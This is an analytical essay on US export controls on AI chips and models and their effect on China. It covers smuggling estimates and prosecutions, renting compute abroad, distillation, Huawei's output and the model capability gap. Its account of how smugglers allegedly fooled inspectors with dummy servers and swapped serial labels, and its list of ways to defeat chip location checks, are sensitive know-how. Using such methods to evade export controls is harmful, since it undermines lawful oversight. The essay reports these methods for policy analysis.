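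The essay also notes that Lutnick's letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. On 18 June members of the House asked Commerce whether it had followed the consultation process that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

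Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds that this exempted foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick withdrew them for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems.

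The episode showed that Commerce can take a leading model off the market within hours, whether or not a court would have upheld the order. The order was a poor fit for a strategy aimed at China, because it cut off American customers and allied governments along with any Chinese spies. Now that category 4E091 is gone, the control list has no entry for model parameters, so Commerce would need another letter or a new rule to restrict the next model.

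## Ways around the controls: smuggling, rented computing power and distillation

Chip controls help the United States only if they keep most of the restricted computing power from China. Chinese companies have gotten around them by smuggling chips, renting chips located abroad, and training models on the outputs of American models.

| Route | What crosses the border | Who might notice | Legal position |
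|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Servers containing controlled chips | Server makers, shippers, customs officers and BIS | Illegal under US law, though China allows the resale of such chips |
| Renting abroad | Training data on the way out, a finished model on the way back | The data-centre operator | Generally lawful until November 2026 |
| Distillation | Questions and answers | The company that runs the model | Not illegal in itself, but often a breach of contract |

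### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the eight-bit computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. By this measure, a B200 counts as about 2.3.

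The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up cases from indictments and news investigations in which chips had left legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000.

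The result depends heavily on what share of the smuggling investigators have found. If 150,000 of the listed H100-equivalents really reached China, the total was 600,000 if that was a quarter of the traffic, or 300,000 if it was half. Epoch's median guess was about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The list also includes 111,000 H100-equivalents for the Singapore company Megaspeed, whose case is unresolved. Without them, the list totals about 171,000.

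Other estimates are similar, but they share some methods. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000, and its black-market model is partly based on CNAS's.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch's larger cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may come from ordinary servers or from differences in how customs offices record goods in transit. But the gap covers trade with only one country, and it suggests that smuggling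 of hundreds of thousands of chips is plausible.

Epoch's median estimate of all smuggled chips equals about three-quarters of the 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May 2026. The $1 billion of smuggled chips reported in July 2025 was small compared with the sales that BIS later licensed.

Whether enforcement has failed depends on the comparison. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the controls have kept most advanced chips out of China. It is also about a third of China's own total, and roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the end of 2025. That would be enough for a leading laboratory if one company held it all, but much of the black market seems to deal in smaller lots. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is enough to run models but too few to train a frontier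 one.

### What prosecutors have caught

The largest American case concerns servers made by the Californian company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert them to China: the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself, and a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks in spring 2025.

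The manufacturer's compliance staff and the Commerce Department both inspected the buyer's stock. The defendants allegedly prepared for these visits by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Before the government's inspection, surveillance cameras filmed the broker and another man using a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial numbers. An inspector who compared the numbers with a sales list might have found nothing wrong.

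Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the broker signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). The Taiwan manager is a fugitive.

In a smaller case, a Texas man, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Epoch counts only 1,776 of those chips as having reached China. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) describes another case, in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand.

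In Singapore's main case, prosecutors accuse the defendants of fraud, alleging that they lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use their servers. That is an offence in Singapore whether or not the buyers broke American export rules. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers went on to Malaysia and that the investigation began with an anonymous tip. In November the police charged a fifth person and two more firms over 917 servers, bringing the total to five people and six companies, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

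These cases show that investigators can reconstruct a smuggling route, but usually long after the servers are gone. BIS also has few people and little money. In recent years it has stationed only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and the one in Singapore has covered most of Southeast Asia. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. CNAS supported the White House's request to raise the agency's whole budget from $191 million to $313 million.

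### Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. BIS agents also inspected a site in Singapore with local police that June. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes gives this official timeline in *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

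Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed comes from a gap between the number of Nvidia processors it imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. By November 2025, according to the reporting Epoch relies on, those numbers were at least 136,000 and about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in places Nvidia did not see, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look at some of its chips. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but does not show where the chips are.

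On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. They accused him of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, and of arranging for the servers to be shipped to China. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially connected Megaspeed with smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. The indictment charges three men and has not been tested in court. Shao is a fugitive, according to Scribner (2026) in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and in November it announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

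Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part. Huang resigned in November amid reports of a personal tie to a Megaspeed employee, and Nvidia has since reinstated him. On 3 December he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips to China, something he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the leak probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", whom Nvidia could not control.

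Nvidia also says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. In a statement quoted by Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, the company says it blocked sales voluntarily, without an Entity List entry or an "is informed" letter. If that is right, Commerce did not use a simple remedy, though it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter in June 2026.

### Could a chip report where it is?

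Dummy servers can fool an inspector who checks labels, but they could not pass a test that only a genuine chip can answer. Engineers have proposed one that works as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key inside each chip.
2. A reference computer at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
4. The reference computer checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

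A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer sends a message to a chip and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If that computer is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip seem near by relaying the messages through another country, because that only adds delay.

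CNAS proposed that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of export licences. Nvidia developed optional location software in late 2025, and bills in Congress would make such checks compulsory. The technique has several weaknesses:

- **Slow networks.** Congestion can make an honest chip seem far away. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local computer within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border.
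- **Stolen keys.** Someone who extracted a chip's key could answer from another place. Good hardware protection would make this expensive to repeat for thousands of chips.
- **Disconnection.** A smuggler can cut the chip off from the internet. BIS would learn that it was missing, but the chip would still work.
- **Distrust.** Nvidia opposes building in a remote "kill switch", because hackers might learn to use it. Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 about possible tracking features in the H20, and other foreign customers might also prefer chips that Washington cannot monitor.

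Location checks would still be useful. BIS now depends on occasional visits by a small staff, but with location checks it would learn within days of a missed check which buyer had lost control of which chips. The checks would work best on large buyers, who would have trouble explaining why thousands of chips had stopped responding at once, and less well on small resellers, who can disappear after a sale.

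Other proposals focus on the people who handle the chips. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital waybills. These would make paperwork harder to forge, but if the charges in the Super Micro case are true, the manufacturer's own co-founder helped deceive its compliance staff. Rewards for informants may work better against insiders. CNAS proposes copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. An anonymous tip led to Singapore's largest case without a reward.

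### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

A location check would not flag a chip that stays in Malaysia while a Chinese laboratory uses it. The smuggling estimates also leave out such chips, so they understate how much restricted computing power Chinese companies have been able to use.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home. Hard drives make sense because a petabyte of data takes about three months to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. The finished model is much smaller and can fit on a single drive.

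The company behind the trip had earlier rented servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore began scrutinizing AI exports more closely, the Malaysian operator asked the company to register a subsidiary in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware. The arrangement required no smuggling, and the operator knew who its customer was.

Sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies had needed a licence since November 2023, but renting the chips was generally lawful because BIS treated it as a service. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy a server full of H100s, but could usually rent the same server from a Malaysian owner without one.

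The government then made the ownership rule harder to follow. In January 2025 BIS moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May it announced it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Some exporters may have concluded that they could sell to Chinese-owned data centres abroad. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* points out that the guidance also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean BIS expects them to review past sales.

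The guidance did not declare ordinary renting illegal, and it let legitimate data centres keep using chips they already had. But BIS had warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so some rentals could still break the law. A data-centre operator can rarely tell what a model is for, and the armed forces may later use a civilian model. Officials and companies could therefore disagree about whether past deals were legal.

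Politicians have tended to ignore the distinction between smuggling chips and renting computing power. At the December hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, grouped "remote access workarounds" with smuggling (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Most of the renting he objected to broke no rule at the time. It continued because BIS had left the gap open, so it is evidence of a badly designed control more than of poor enforcement.

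The November 2026 rule closed much of that gap, and enforcement now depends on whether data centre operators know their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a "know your customer" scheme, similar to banks' identity checks. Operators have contracts, payments and usage records, so they should be able to identify a large tenant more easily than a customs officer can spot a mislabelled box. The checks could still miss a tenant with a local name and a hidden Chinese owner. Senators have also asked Commerce to address the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which can use chips that never leave the United States.

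### Distillation

A laboratory that wants to distil an American model needs only an account with the company that runs it or with a reseller.

Distillation takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each contain 2 billion tokens and, at $20 per million tokens, would cost $40,000. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on them takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, one five-thousandth of what its original training on 10 trillion tokens requires. The 757 H200s that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence could complete this training in little more than an hour.

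Distillation has limits. The laboratory must already have a capable model, which takes far more computing power to build than distillation requires. Copied answers are also a poor substitute for letting a model attempt difficult tasks and learn from its own results. Some American companies make copying harder by showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common in the industry and is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. They are right, but this does not address the complaint that Chinese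 companies broke the terms under which they obtained the American models' answers.

People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped China. In a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official was defending an accusation and Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering.

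The public evidence suggests that distillation explains only part of China's progress. It may explain why a Chinese model answers like an American one, but it does not explain the work on efficient model designs that Chinese laboratories have published and others have adopted. The lag of some months behind American models does not prove copying either, because a shortage of chips could also cause it. A better test would be to cut off access to American models and see whether the gap grew.

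Preventing distillation would be difficult. An AI company can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but a distiller can spread them over thousands of accounts, and many honest customers also send automated requests. Stricter identity checks would help but would also turn away some legitimate users. Chip controls barely affect the copying, although a Chinese company still needs chips to run the distilled model for its customers.

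## What the controls have done to China's computing power and models

Export controls that let some chips through are still worth having if they leave Chinese laboratories with far fewer chips and the shortage slows their model development. China has much less computing power than the United States, but its best models trail American ones by only months. Nobody knows how far they would trail if Washington had never restricted chips.

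### How much computing power China has

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI, which tracks chips through customs records and adds Chinese-made chips. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share leaves out the many chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

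Shortly after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, ChinaTalk published an estimate that included rented chips. Like Epoch's smuggling estimate, it is in H100-equivalents.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
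| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had produced worldwide. Legal purchases are the most certain part, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. For smuggling and renting, ChinaTalk gave each unknown, such as the size of a particular cluster, a range of plausible values. A computer then drew a value from every range and calculated the total, repeating this 200,000 times. The result depends heavily on the ranges. Adjusting for news of the Super Micro case alone raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

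The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends. It is probably too wide unless the errors have a common cause, because the four sources are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. A colleague also estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models would need for training and for serving customers, and got nearly the same result. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

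Rented chips are the largest source, and the November rule targets them. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a forecast that China's rented computing power would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If BIS enforces the rule well, China will lose much of that growth.

China seems to be shorter of chips than of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the power capacity of Chinese data centres at more than 24 gigawatts, or 43 per cent of the American total of 56, whereas China's share of AI chips is only a seventh of America's. The comparison is rough, because many data centres do ordinary computing and published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen.

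### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images for Epoch AI. They worked as follows:

1. They looked for buildings with dense cooling equipment on the roof, because AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones. This ruled out one of the campus's three zones, where the buildings look nearly identical but have few cooling towers.
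2. From the type, size and number of cooling units on the four remaining buildings, they worked out how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much electricity the computers could use. The answer was 286 megawatts.
3. They checked which buildings were running. In some images the cooling fans have coloured "ghosts", which means that they were turning. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.
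4. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

The result for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or about 12 per cent at the top of the range. The fourth step is the weakest, because satellite images do not show which chips are inside a building or how many of the racks are full, but an error there would have to be enormous to close the gap.

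Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. According to Epoch AI's records, the world's largest data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, a size Horinger reached in August 2026. By this measure China is two years behind, and the gap is growing. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the doubling continues, Horinger will by then have about 3 per cent of the largest data centre's capacity.

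### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

Huawei is making many more chips than it did a year ago, but Nvidia is too. These are Epoch AI's median estimates:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 is almost four times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

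Part of the problem is that SMIC lacks ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Without them, its best production line fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million on the TSMC line that will make Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch does not expect China to have comparable machines of its own until after 2030.

Low yields make this worse. A yield is the share of dies, the individual pieces of silicon, that come off the line in working order. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly

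yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

so it drops quickly as dies get larger. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, but 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre ones. Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, has two dies of about the larger size, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, its flagship of 2026, Huawei relies much more on SMIC and has gone down to about the smaller size. The 950 does about half as many eight-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On that measure it is weaker than the 910C, which Cottier and Bye rate at 0.76 of an H100.

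High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce its own. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, Epoch thinks about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory and only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The other 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower, ordinary memory. Huawei designed the 950PR to read users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and keeps the faster memory for chips that generate the answers.

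Epoch projects that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. That is a pessimistic baseline, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which make up half of this year's production. Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's if measured by memory speed, which matters most for generating text. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia is making now.

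### Statements by Chinese developers

Chinese companies have commented on the shortage repeatedly, and their statements do not all agree:

- **August 2025.** A Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms led by Huawei had largely overcome the American restrictions, as reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.
- **January 2026.** Chinese technology leaders played down hopes of overtaking the United States because of the gap in computing power, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).
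- **April 2026.** DeepSeek warned that it could serve only a limited volume of requests to its new V4 model until the second half of the year, when Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were due, the South China Morning Post reported. It expected to cut the price of the larger version as Huawei scaled up production, according to Fortune (2026).
- **November 2026.** A researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises the report, adds that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.
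- **December 2026.** DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

Huawei's August 2025 claim deserves the least weight, because Huawei sells the chips it was praising and Epoch's production figures contradict the claim. DeepSeek risked more with its April warning, because saying that it could not serve every customer does not help a company sell a new product. The warning is therefore good evidence that chips were limiting what a leading Chinese laboratory could do. The December statement is consistent with the warning, since the new chips arrived and were used for real work.

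But DeepSeek's December statement is about serving a finished model, which is easier than training one across thousands of chips. Huawei's training software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a run, according to Epoch. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a later claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can now train large models, though probably at a higher cost.

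### How far behind the models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI used a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and bases the chance of success on the difference between them. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

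The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only two months. The gap is largest on tests whose questions are not public. V4 scored 46 per cent on a private set of abstract puzzles, against 79 per cent for GPT-5.5, but 97 per cent against 100 on a published mathematics competition. Published questions may have been in a model's training data, and a test on which both models score close to 100 per cent cannot show much of a gap. CAISI is part of a government that would like to find an American lead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

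Epoch AI, using its own index of model capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. DeepSeek's researchers put the lag at three to six months in internal discussions in October, according to Parekh's summary.

The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that some of the difference between these figures comes from how the lag is defined. Suppose American laboratories release a model that scores 50 in January and another that scores 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if the lag is counted from the January model, which it beats, and two months behind if it is counted from the July model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 55 in April, which makes the lag five months.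 CAISI drew trend lines of this kind.

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's annual AI Index, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 per cent. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. Then, on 8 December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten ranked by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, compared with 4 in January.

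That increase from 4 points to 18 overstates how much the gap has widened, because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks for AI agents, on which Chinese models are weaker. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. American companies had just released several models, so the next Chinese releases could reverse some of that growth.

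The gap also varies by task. In tests of hacking ability in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The average lag therefore understates the American advantage in cyber operations, the military use in which a short lead matters most.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

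China's largest data centres are about two years behind the American record, while its best models are four to eight months behind. One reason for the difference is that Chinese laboratories have not relied on Chinese data centres. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, and those chips were vital to training Kimi K3, according to Parekh. Horinger is therefore a good measure of what Huawei can build, but not of the computing power Moonshot had.

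A country also needs only a small part of its computing power to train one good model. One per cent of ChinaTalk's total is 28,000 H100-equivalents. In three months at 40 per cent of peak speed, these would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ sixteen-bit operations, fifteen times as many as the 100-billion-parameter model in the background section needed. American companies use much of their larger supply to serve customers. China's shortage may therefore affect its AI firms' revenue more than the quality of its best model. Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Low prices also explain some of that gap.

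Adding chips also brings diminishing returns, because each further step in model ability tends to take several times the computation of the last. A laboratory with seven times as many chips as a rival might therefore be only a step or two ahead.

A laboratory that comes second also needs less computation than the leader, because it knows that the goal is reachable and often which method reached it, so it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Chinese and American researchers publish a good deal, and Chinese laboratories have been unusually open about how to make models cheaper to train and run. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, a laboratory that arrives eight months late would need about half of what the leader used. That reduction is significant, but much too small to offset a sevenfold shortage of chips on its own.

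Chinese companies' efficiency also has limits. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, according to Huxiu. In April, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its closest American counterpart on five of seven tests. Chinese developers' cost advantage may have been temporary.

Distillation explains some of the rest. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that China's lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine if American companies shut off distillation completely. By their estimate, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, which is a large part of what keeps China close. The researchers had inside knowledge and were talking among themselves, so their estimate is better evidence than most public statements, but it is still a forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic began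 policing distillation much more aggressively in September. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index has recently widened, as one would expect if that worked, but it widened too soon afterward, and alongside too many American releases, to show that the policing was the cause.

### Is the delay long enough?

China would probably have trailed somewhat even without the controls, because American laboratories had more money, more experience and an early start. The controls therefore probably don't account for the whole lag of seven or eight months. If China would have been three months behind without them, for example, they have added four or five. Epoch's figures since 2023 can't show how much the controls added, because they all date from after the first controls.

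A lead of a few months gives armed forces little advantage outside cyber operations. It would matter far more if laboratories could turn chips directly into research, and there are signs of this. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Huxiu also cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. Such a laboratory can give each human researcher more chips, and if AI agents do the research, it can also run many more researchers. The gap in models might then begin to grow toward the size of the gap in chips, as supporters of the controls expect. The gap in scores has been widening for only one month, which is not enough to show that this has begun.

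### What would have happened without the controls

Supporters of the export controls note that Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Opponents cite Epoch AI's finding that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, and quoted the complaint that American policy had "already largely backfired".

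China's effort to make its own chips is older than the controls. Segal described large state investment in 2019, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China had been producing chips for years before the AI boom. The effort accelerated after the controls began, and *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), an article on a Hangzhou government page, credits them with speeding up China's push for self-sufficiency. That explanation is plausible because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia need other suppliers, although local officials like to present foreign pressure as a spur.

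A simple calculation suggests that the controls have reduced China's supply of AI chips in 2026. Suppose, as generously as possible to the controls' opponents, that Huawei would have made no chips this year without them. The controls would then have added Huawei's entire output of 880,000 H100-equivalents to Chinese supply. They would still have reduced that supply overall unless Chinese companies would otherwise have bought less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's production. By May, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell Chinese companies more than 3.4 million H200-class chips, about four times Huawei's output. Even if only half of those applications reflected real orders, China has lost more than it has gained. Smuggled and rented chips make up part of the loss, but they cost more and their supply is less secure.

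Beijing's own choices caused part of the shortage, so the sum does not measure the effect of US policy alone. Beijing has blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones, and Nvidia stopped all sales to China on 17 November. Beijing might have chosen differently if it had trusted Washington to keep supplying chips.

The calculation also leaves out the 2030s. If the controls lead China to build its own lithography machines five years sooner, the United States could trade its main chokepoint for a few years' advantage. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Epoch's projections suggest that the US advantage in chips will last until at least 2030, but they cannot show how much longer it would have lasted without the controls.

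Better data could narrow the disagreement:

| What to measure | If the controls hold China back | If they mainly strengthen Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of renting an H100 in China, compared with elsewhere | Stays much higher | Falls to about the same |
| Chinese chip output, compared with plans made before October 2022 | Close to the plans or below them | Well above them |
| Progress in chipmaking tools under control, compared with uncontrolled ones | Slower for the controlled tools | Faster for the controlled tools |
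| Lag of Chinese models during 2027 | Grows | Stays the same or shrinks |

Chinese laboratories' chip purchases when they are free to choose are less informative than they seem. By ChinaTalk's count, they bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s while those were legal, although Huawei was already selling Ascends. This shows that the controls deprive the laboratories of chips they want, but also that the controls send Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had.

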